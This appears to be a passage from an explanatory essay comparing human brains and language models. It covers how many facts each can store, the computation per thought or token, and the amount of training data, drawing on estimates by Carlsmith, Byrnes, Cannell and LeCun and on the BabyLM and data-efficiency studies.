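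OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4 per cent of the questions on the sixth level correctly. On the seventh, the best models scored between 22 and 28 per cent, partly through lucky guesses. Each level has equal weight and the boundaries between levels depend on which questions other models could answer, so GPT-5.5's overall score is not the share of all facts it has stored.

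The scores also don't measure how often models hallucinate. GPT-5.5 missed 17.4 per cent of the marks, but Li's main score treats a false answer and "I don't know" the same way, which penalises caution. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 per cent, down from 73.5 per cent for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. Models do invent answers. When Li asked GPT-4o about a Chinese hacking contest in May 2024, it correctly identified the contest as real but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges.

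No people took Li's test, so it can't be used to work out how many times more a model knows than a person. One person would be very unlikely to come close to these scores in all 16 areas, and the models' knowledge is almost certainly far broader. The storage experiments put a rough limit on how many times more a model could know. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold at most 2 trillion bits of fact. This is 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person, 20 times Byrnes's original maximum and twice his revised one. Hinton's "thousand times" could therefore be right, but only if people store about as little as Landauer thought.

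Specialists can still know more than a model about their own field. In 345 of the questions, Li named a computer scientist and asked for the person's specialism and one item connected with their work, such as a paper, a system or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably answer for researchers whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times, though close colleagues of those researchers would find the question easy. Specialists know many such details that hardly anyone has written down, so a model that learns from text has little chance to pick them up. But these details are a small part of what a person knows, so they reduce the gap in total knowledge only slightly.

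### Why language models were larger than image models

In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge noticed that models seemed to need fewer parameters than the brain for images and sound, but not for language. The image generator Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters, and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has 1.6 billion. Both seemed to him to match or exceed people, although he estimated that the visual cortex has the equivalent of 100 billion parameters or more. Language models appeared to need hundreds of billions, roughly as many as he expected the brain's language areas to have. If brains store information wastefully, one might expect models to need fewer parameters than the brain for language too.

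He considered several explanations. The visual cortex has to handle moving scenes and combine the views from two eyes, which an image generator doesn't. It also needs many copies of the same circuit, such as a separate edge detector for every part of the visual field, while a program can slide one detector across a whole picture and reuse the same few parameters. Image generators improve a picture over many steps, so they may need fewer parameters because they use them repeatedly. Another possibility was that developers were bad at training language models.

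In 2024, Millidge chose poor training as the explanation. By then, models with 7 billion parameters were outperforming GPT-3, mainly because developers had realised that earlier large models were trained on too little text for their size. He now thought that about 70 billion parameters were enough to cover most of the human range in language, compared with 1 to 10 billion for vision and sound. This reduced the gap from two or three orders of magnitude to about one. He concluded that the brain may use its parameters very inefficiently, possibly because of poor data, biological limits on its design or worse learning algorithms.

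His answer works better for skills than for facts. Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 whose sizes are public. For a given number of parameters, factual-knowledge scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had followed the trend on reasoning tests, where the model size needed for a given ability has halved every three and a half months. Li's data start too late to show whether better training also helped small models overtake GPT-3 on facts. Since September 2023, though, small models have become more skilful without becoming noticeably more knowledgeable, so a model the size of Stable Diffusion may eventually write well but is unlikely to know as much as GPT-5.5.

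### Hinton's better learning algorithm

Hinton explains the gap by suggesting that backpropagation may be a better way of learning than the brain's. At the CBMM panel, he said he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but no longer really did.

There are good reasons to think that backpropagation stores information densely. It calculates how every parameter affects the error, whereas a synapse probably can adjust using only the signals that reach it. Morris and colleagues also cite research going back to 1965 that found that single-layer networks, the simplest kind, can store at most 2 bits per parameter. Trained language models store facts at the same density and can use them to answer questions.

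But the gap may arise partly because a synapse and a parameter aren't equivalent units, and correcting for this could widen or narrow it. A synapse may have several adjustable properties besides its strength, such as how quickly it recovers after a signal. The pattern of connections in a brain also holds information, while a short program can describe the wiring of a language model. Counting these would raise the estimate of the brain's capacity, so its knowledge would fill even less of it. However, the duplicated circuits that Millidge described add synapses without adding knowledge. A language model avoids this duplication by applying the same parameters to every token it reads.

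Much of the brain is also used for other things. If Landauer's billion bits were all in a tenth of the brain's synapses, in line with Byrnes's guess about the cortex, the gap would shrink from a factor of 200,000 to 20,000. Byrnes's own figures wouldn't change, because they assume the rest of the cortex is equally full. So this objection can reduce the gap by a factor of about ten, but can't close it.

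The amount of input is a more serious problem for Hinton's inference. At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, filling 100 trillion synapses with 2 bits each would take about 950,000 years. We should therefore expect a very low figure per synapse from any brain with this many synapses and such a slow intake, however well it learns. Language models read far more text than a person could, partly because they are digital. Developers can run many identical copies of a model on different texts and combine what they learn, which brains can't do. Hinton mentioned such copies at the panel as a reason to think that digital intelligence might be better. But the copies increase how much a system can read, and that advantage would exist even if the brain's learning algorithm were just as good.

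A better way to compare the algorithms is by how much each learns from the same experience, and the biography experiments suggest that people learn more. The models needed 1,000 encounters with each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person could learn the 47.6 bits about one invented individual in about 24 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they were being filled to their limit and would probably have needed fewer encounters if they had had spare capacity. Still, backpropagation could easily be better than the brain at fitting many facts into few connections but worse at learning a fact quickly.

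## How much computation a thought or a word takes

A model can store many facts in few parameters and still need a lot of arithmetic to use them. A model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s when it writes at the pace of speech. Because neurons don't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers, researchers estimate the brain's computation as the FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work. Under the main estimates, the computation needed for the brain's language areas ranges from about as much as the model's to thousands of times more.

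### Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found it plausible that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform any mental task a brain can. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method, a common one, multiplies the number of synapses by the signal rate and the FLOP per signal.

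| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Signals reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Signals crossing all synapses per second | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire 10 to 100 times a second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the energy this takes limits their average rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 times a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire.

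The low figure of 1 FLOP per signal comes from a simple model of a synapse. An arriving signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate this with one addition. In a real neuron, the effect of a signal also changes over milliseconds, which may influence when the neuron fires. One researcher allowed 40 FLOP to reproduce that, and Carlsmith allowed 100 to leave room for other complications.

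A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. This could take a lot of compute even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because the simulation might have to update every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived. At that rate, a simple neuron model takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. For 86 billion neurons, the total is between 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> and about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10<sup>17</sup> for the whole brain. The top of Carlsmith's range is therefore enough to run a fairly detailed model of every neuron, but the bottom is too low for even a simple one.

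Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, add the most uncertainty to this part of the estimate. In simple models, a neuron adds up all its inputs and applies one further operation to the total. Real dendrites seem to do some processing before the signals reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that their tree shape keeps the extra computation small. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding each one takes 1 FLOP, and the further operation takes 10. Without processing in the dendrites, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs arrive on ten branches, and each branch applies its own operation before passing on its result, the total is 1,120 FLOP, or 11 per cent more.

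The argument is weaker if a simulation has to update every branch each millisecond. Even at the high rate of one signal per second at each synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives only about one signal per millisecond. Updating hundreds of branches could then take far more computation than processing that signal.

One experiment suggests that imitating dendrites may take a lot of computation. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. They needed seven layers, which take about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to run. At that rate per neuron, imitating the whole brain would take 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this strong evidence, partly because the researchers thought a smaller network might work. He also points out that something can be hard to predict without being a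 powerful computer, such as a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. Estimates made by a different method also fall near the middle of his range. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with a billion calculations per second, then scaled this up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. In 2019, Eric Drexler compared several deep learning systems with the brain and concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and an AI system may do only part of what the matching brain area does.

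Copying the brain's biology would take more computation than matching its abilities. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that an emulation would need from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, for one that follows single molecules. People at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. It is hard to test which details matter. In 1986, scientists mapped the connections of a worm with only 302 neurons, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

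All of Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computation that should be enough, and the minimum may be much lower. He compares the problem to planning a bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### Byrnes's lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method but arrives at no more than 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. He rejects the count of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, which seems to come partly from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and partly from a calculation that treats every neuron like a pyramidal cell, a type of cortical neuron with thousands of synapses. Byrnes also thinks 0.1 signals per second is a better guess than 1 for each synapse. At those rates, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would carry 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>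 signals per second. Cannell accepts this estimate but argues that graphics chips would need far more operations to imitate such a sparsely connected network.

Byrnes allows 1 FLOP per signal. He cites a model of cortical neurons in which synapses and dendrites do little more than simple logic, such as detecting that two signals have arrived together. A chip could do this with much less than 1 FLOP per signal. But this is only one model, and Byrnes strongly suspects that synapses and dendrites also do other things.

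He also expects that programming the brain's algorithms directly would take much less computation than imitating neurons, just as a laptop multiplies faster when it isn't simulating a pocket calculator. He guesses that this could reduce the computation by a factor of 100, but admits that he gives no justification for the number. At 0.1 signals per second, the brain needs 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. A hundredfold reduction would bring the whole brain down to 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, a quarter of what a 50-billion-parameter model needs to write at speaking pace.

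Nobody knows how to write such a program, so the extra factor of 100 is a guess about future software. The ceiling of 10<sup>14</sup> is plausible for a well-designed program with the brain's abilities, but it is probably too low for a simulated brain, since updating 86 billion simple neuron models every millisecond would take at least four times as much computation.

### Two FLOP per parameter for each token

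The computation in a language model is much easier to count. The computer multiplies the number arriving on each connection by that connection's parameter, then adds the result to the receiving neuron's total. Those are two operations, so a model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token. It also compares the current token with earlier ones, which takes extra operations that don't involve parameters. These add little for short texts but more for long ones.

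GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for each token, which takes 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. A model with 50 billion active parameters takes 10<sup>11</sup>. Someone talking briskly says about three words, or four tokens, a second. Generating text at that pace takes the second model 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s.

Models that reason before they answer use more computation per word of the answer. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 100-token answer, it performs 11 times as many operations as it would for the answer alone. A person may also think before speaking, so a fair comparison has to include the preparation on both sides.

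### The size of the brain's language areas

A fairer comparison uses only the brain's language areas. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a core language network made up of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers find these areas with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They scan people as they read or hear sentences, and then sequences of made-up words. Areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are involved in language.

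In July 2026, MIT reported that Evelina Fedorenko's group had searched the scans of 772 people for weaker responses outside the core network. They found 17 more regions, including parts of the cerebellum and hippocampus. About 490 of these people had also memorised the positions of flashing squares, so the researchers could check whether a region responded specifically to language or to any demanding task. Three of the five regions in the cerebellum also responded to tasks without language.

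Published figures for the size of these areas differ. MIT gives about 5 per cent of the brain's volume, while the abstract of *The extended language network*, which describes the same research, gives about 1.2 per cent. Both compare the total to a strawberry, which fits the lower figure better. In a brain of 1.3 litres, 1.2 per cent would make a ball 3 centimetres across, and 5 per cent would make one 5 centimetres across.

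Byrnes's tenth of the cortex is a larger share because it includes areas that store general knowledge as well as those that process language. A chatbot does both jobs, but in people they seem to be at least partly separate. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) explains that damage to the language network can leave sophisticated thought intact in someone who can no longer express it or tell words apart. In people, much of the knowledge that a chatbot uses in its answers must therefore be stored outside the language network.

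A cruder count comes closer to Byrnes's guess. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how the brain represents meaning, uses a standard map that divides each half of the cortex into 180 areas. The study lists 23 of them as language regions, or 13 per cent by number, excluding the early hearing areas. The areas differ in size, and some of the tissue in them may not be selective for language, so 10 per cent seems reasonable for language and general knowledge together, but too high for language alone.

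If computation is spread evenly through the brain, these shares give a rough comparison with the 50-billion-parameter model at speaking pace. With Byrnes's total of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, 1.2 per cent of the brain needs three times as much computation as the model, and 10 per cent needs 25 times as much. With a total of 10<sup>13</sup>, these shares need 0.3 to 2.5 times as much as the model. At the top of Carlsmith's range, they need 3,000 to 25,000 times as much. The even spread is only an approximation, because the cerebellum, for example, has at least half of the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses.

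### Computation per thought

In 2023, Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 did about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the human cortex. He assumed a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the cortex runs at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and a tenth of it does the kind of work GPT-3 does, one thought takes 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP. For GPT-3, he counted a forward pass, which produces a token, and a backward pass, the backpropagation step of training. Counting both makes sense if the brain learns while it thinks. He estimated that the two passes together take 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the figure for the brain.

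That is too low for GPT-3. A forward pass alone takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because for each connection the computer calculates how the error depends on the parameter and also passes the error back to the previous layer. Each of these steps requires a multiplication and an addition. Together, the two passes take 6 FLOP per parameter, or about 10<sup>12</sup> in total, which reduces the model's advantage from a factor of ten to about three.

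Cannell's estimates for the brain and GPT-3 were closer. He started from 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for the brain, which gives 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per thought. For GPT-3, he rounded the size up to 200 billion parameters and allowed 4 FLOP per parameter for the double pass, which gives 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. On these figures, the brain needs less than half as much computation as the model. If the brain runs at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, it needs about four times as much as the model, so Cannell concluded that the two are roughly equal within the uncertainty. With the standard 6 FLOP per parameter and his lower estimate of the brain's speed, GPT-3 needs 3.5 times as much computation as the brain.

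The next table shows the computation the brain needs for a 0.3-second thought, divided by the computation a model needs for a forward and backward pass. A number below 1 means the brain needs less.

| Whole brain (FLOP/s) and share used | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 50 billion active parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup>, 10 per cent | 30 | 100 | 700 |
| 10<sup>14</sup>, 10 per cent | 3 | 10 | 70 |
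| 10<sup>13</sup>, 10 per cent | 0.3 | 1 | 7 |
| 10<sup>14</sup>, 1.2 per cent | 0.3 | 1 | 9 |
| 10<sup>13</sup>, 1.2 per cent | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Small modern models are now a better comparison than GPT-3. By 2024, models with 7 billion parameters were outperforming GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so better training has cut the computation needed for GPT-3's abilities by a factor of about 25. On most of these estimates, a small modern model needs less computation per token than the brain needs per thought.

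However, a token may accomplish much less than a thought. A person speaks about one word in 0.3 seconds, but in that time may also notice a flaw in an argument or decide where the conversation should go next. A reasoning model might need hundreds of tokens to do the same. If a model needs 100 tokens to match one human thought, every number in the table falls by a factor of 100, and the brain uses less computation than the model in every row except the top one, where the result depends on the model.

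The table also compares two different things: the arithmetic a model does and the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain. A high figure for the brain may mean only that arithmetic is an inefficient way to imitate neurons. Byrnes used his result to argue against Cannell's view that the brain spreads information over many synapses to save computation. Because the numbers on both sides are so uncertain, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

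### Whether models and brains do the same work

Cannell believes that language models and the brain's language areas mostly perform the same computations on very different hardware, because the task determines the solution. He relies on studies that use language models to predict brain activity. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text in a scanner, and the researchers run the same text through a model. The researchers then fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the numbers inside the model, and test it on text they didn't use for fitting.

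Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict everything in them. Researchers can find the limit, called the noise ceiling, by playing the same story to the same person several times. Whatever differs between repetitions is noise. *SCRIBE* calculates a ceiling this way for each small block of brain tissue and filters the blocks with a threshold of 0.4. If noise limits a model to explaining 40 per cent of the variation in a block, a model that explains 30 per cent has reached three-quarters of the ceiling.

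In *The neural architecture of language*, one of the studies Cannell cites, the most powerful models predicted brain responses as well as the noise in the data allowed. In another study, the order of the layers in GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, matched the order in which activity unfolded in the brain's language areas. But after surprising words, the researchers also saw brain activity that had no counterpart in the model.

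Byrnes doubts that such results show that the brain and the networks use the same method. He imagines scientists who know only networks that learn a separate edge detector for each place in a picture, and have never thought of sliding one detector across the whole picture. In his example, the visual cortex uses the sliding method, though he doesn't believe it does in reality. The scientists' networks would still learn similar features in similar layers and predict brain activity well, so the scientists might conclude that the brain works the same way. The networks and the brain would differ in how much data they need and how they handle unfamiliar pictures, but many experiments wouldn't test either.

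Carlsmith raises a similar problem about models of single neurons. Someone could predict a lot about a conversation from common sounds, changes in volume and how people take turns, without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in the chip, and they found interesting patterns in the data, but the patterns didn't explain how the chip processes information.

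The prediction studies are good evidence that models and brains represent some of the same features of language, since a model that ignored those features would predict new text badly. They are much weaker evidence that models and brains need similar amounts of computation. Looking up a product in a multiplication table takes far fewer steps than long multiplication but gives the same answer, and you can't tell from a formula that matches only the answers how many steps produced them.

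## How much data people and models learn from

A child learns to talk from tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on tens of trillions. The ratio is several hundred thousand to one, but it exaggerates how much better people learn, because the models also learn far more. When people and models get similar data, people's advantage is much smaller and sometimes disappears.

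### Counting the words

The BabyLM project, in which researchers compete to train models on small amounts of text, estimates that a child takes in at most about 100 million words by age 13. Recordings of families suggest that young children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, which would be 26 to 91 million over 13 years. Reading for half an hour a day at 150 words a minute adds only 1.6 million words a year.

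Higher estimates describe limits that nobody reaches. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a critical essay about language models, calculates 105 million words by the age of four by assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. It calls this "ludicrously high" and suggests that the real number is 10 to 100 times lower. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of computing, gives a figure of 10 billion words for an older person, which would take five words a second, day and night, for 64 years.

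Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. In the same year, Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Arcee, a smaller American company, used 17 trillion for Trinity Large, released in January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish totals for their leading models. At three quarters of a word per token, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times BabyLM's figure for a 13-year-old. For the range of 26 to 91 million words, the ratio is between 300,000 and a million.

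Developers don't need this much text to get a capable model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cheapest way to train a model to a given quality uses about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers now use up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, or 16 trillion for the same model, because a small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a larger one of the same quality. Part of the ratio therefore reflects the cost of running models.

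The ratio also doesn't account for how much each learner ends up knowing. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold at most 470 billion bits of factual knowledge, or 0.017 bits for every word in its training text. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult has learned 12.5 million bits of English. If that took 100 million words, the adult learned 0.125 bits per word, about seven times the model's maximum. This comparison is rough, since adults have encountered more than 100 million words and also learn by seeing and hearing things. But it suggests that the model is trained on far more text mainly because it has more to learn.

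### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM competition tests what models can learn from as much text as a child gets. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for entries to the third competition, keeps the main track's limit of 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million. Much of the text is simple writing or speech, including speech to children. Many of the tests concern grammar. A typical one gives the model two sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct one.

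*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first competition scored higher on its tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy sentences first, but this mostly didn't help. Changing the network's design or what it had to predict worked better.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025) reports that the best entries in the competition's 100-million-word track beat those of earlier years. One winner was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring text with many words missing. Entries that used more compute didn't always score higher, so some of the improvement came from better methods.

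The grammar these models learn is incomplete. In the question "What did the girl eat?", "what" stands for the thing eaten, even though it comes at the other end of the sentence. GPT-2 models trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens of child-oriented text partly learned this kind of link, but often failed to apply it to other constructions or to recognise where English forbids it. But models from the 2024 competition learned various unusual constructions, including some that look just like ordinary ones. The amount of text a child encounters therefore contains enough information to learn much of English grammar without any inborn knowledge of it, but current models don't extract all of that information.

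Children also see what people are talking about. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames to the words the child was hearing at that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers tested only 22 words, and the network didn't learn to talk, but about 1 per cent of a small child's waking life was enough for it to learn what some common words refer to.

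### More computation instead of more text

Companies also have a practical reason to study learning from limited data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 forecast that training sets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. Computing power is growing much faster than this stock, so several groups have asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited.

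Kim and colleagues tried the obvious approach, training larger networks and going through the same text repeatedly, with 200 million tokens of web text (about 150 million words). After too many passes, called epochs, the networks overfitted, which means they learned the peculiarities of the training text and became worse at predicting new text. Larger networks also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

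They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it, which favours common patterns over quirks of a single passage. The best setting for large networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with it every increase in size improved the results.

Kim and colleagues got even better results by training several networks on the same text, each from different random parameters, and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that text often contains several clues to the next word, and each network tends to rely on just one, which varies by chance between networks. Kim and colleagues estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17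 times as much text to match all their methods combined. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to train the best language model on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is within the range a 13-year-old has encountered. The winner is the model with the lowest loss on unseen web text. Loss is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually appear. The starting loss in February 2026 was 3.402, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing between about 30 equally likely tokens. By 23 April, entrants had reduced it to 3.001, equivalent to about 20 tokens.

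In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went slightly further with a way to build an ensemble that takes less compute. They periodically raise the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, and then lower it again. Raising it pushes the network away from the solution it has found, and they save a copy once it settles into a new one. Two training runs produce 128 copies this way. Each new copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions, which add no new text but contain more detail than the text itself. For example, where the next word in a passage is "sofa", the predictions can also show that "couch" was nearly as likely.

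| Method | Text used (tokens) | Ordinary training needs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, large networks and ensembles (projected limit) | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Mandal and colleagues, ordinary ensemble | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Mandal and colleagues, *q0* | 100 million | 1.3 billion |

The rows use different versions of ordinary training, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that better methods can already match ordinary training with about a tenth of the text. We don't know whether this would hold for trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues expect their gain to persist with more text, but this is also an extrapolation.

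Saving text this way takes a great deal of computation. The April record took 68 hours on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which on the contest's scale is about 27,000 times the compute used to train a simple model on one pass through the same text. An ensemble also takes a lot of computation to run, because every network in it processes each token. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by training one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight, which kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

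More compute helps only if the training settings change too. Baron and colleagues found that under an earlier recipe, which kept the settings fixed, results were predicted to get worse beyond about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. They worked out how weight decay and the learning rate should change with the size of the network, the amount of text and the number of epochs. At 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, their method reduced the number of equally likely tokens by 14 per cent compared with the earlier recipe's best result.

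Another way to get more from a small amount of text is to have a model rewrite it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), adding 32 reworded versions of every document helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations that lead from one piece to the next raised this to 1.8 times. However, the additions were written by Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The final model's abilities therefore draw on more text than its own 200 million tokens, though a child can also benefit from teachers who have read far more.

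Even the best of these models understand far less than a 13-year-old does. The strongest version of *q0* correctly answered 49 per cent of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Predicting text is also a poor test of what people learn. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to be better than people at guessing the next token, although people understand far more of what they read.

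### The same data for both learners

Gwern argues that networks are about as good as people and animals at learning from small amounts of data when the comparison is like for like. The best example is a 2023 study of newborn chicks by Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood. They raised chicks in chambers where the chicks saw only one object, then tested whether the chicks could recognise it from new angles. The researchers recreated the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around would see and trained networks on these images. The networks had no labels and learned from the fact that views close together in time usually show the same thing. They solved the same recognition task as the chicks.

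This is good evidence that networks can learn to recognise objects from no more visual experience than an animal gets. But the experiment tested only one simple ability. The researchers also had to train a small classifier to read the answer from the network, while a chick walks towards the familiar object.

People seem to need fewer games than AI to master a board game. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that DeepMind's AlphaGo trained on the equivalent of 400,000 games of Go before it reached champion level, while a professional might play 40,000 in ten years. The later AlphaZero needed about 4 million games, 100 times as many as the professional, based on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each and 100 positions per game. The essay gives only 40,000 games because it miscalculates the total as 4 million positions instead of 400 million. DeepMind counts 44 million games in AlphaZero's full training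 run in chess, although the program was already better than any person long before the end.

AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself, while professional players have teachers and books of other people's games. It also examines many possible continuations before every move. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that people imagine at most a tenth as many positions per move, so they seem to learn more from each one. EfficientZero, a later DeepMind-style program, reached human level on Atari video games after two hours of play. It simulated a huge number of game states, again replacing experience with computation.

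Another fair test is to have a model translate a language it has hardly seen before. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea speak, and had them translate using only these materials. One person learned Kalamang from the same materials. The study scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about as well as the person.

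The models may not have learned in the same way, though. Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that nearly all the benefit came from the book's example translations, not its explanations of grammar. The results fit Hinton's claim that large trained models learn new tasks about as efficiently as people, but the models first needed to read trillions of tokens in other languages. A person who studies Kalamang also knows at least one language already, but learned it from far less text.

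### Whether the senses supply the missing data

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that children receive more data than language models do. In a 2024 calculation, he assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes per second, which gives a total of about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. He put the text used to train a large language model at 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, a fiftieth as much. In later versions of the argument, he assumed 1 byte per second per fibre, which brings the two totals much closer.

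Gwern replies that the raw amount means little, because most of what people see is predictable. Someone staring at a computer screen receives nearly the same image every second. Estimates of a picture's content usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At 1,000 tokens per picture, a child who saw one picture every waking second until the age of 13 would take in about 270 billion tokens. This is less than a hundredth of Qwen3's training text, and most of the pictures would hardly differ from the one before.

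At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, LeCun's four-year-old would have taken in only about 580 million bits. Qwen3's training text has roughly 160 trillion characters, each worth about one bit, so the model has taken in about 280,000 times as much as the child. The two ways of counting give opposite answers, and neither directly measures how much the input helps with learning.

People born blind provide a better test, because they receive none of the visual data that makes up nearly all of LeCun's total. Yet blind children learn to speak fluently, usually with only small delays, and blind adults can explain how "peeking" differs from "staring". Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn sign language on about the same schedule as hearing children learn speech. Deaf children who get no usable language in their early years often have lasting difficulties with it,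 even though their eyes supply the visual data that LeCun counts. Access to language therefore seems to matter much more for learning it than the number of bytes that arrive through the senses.

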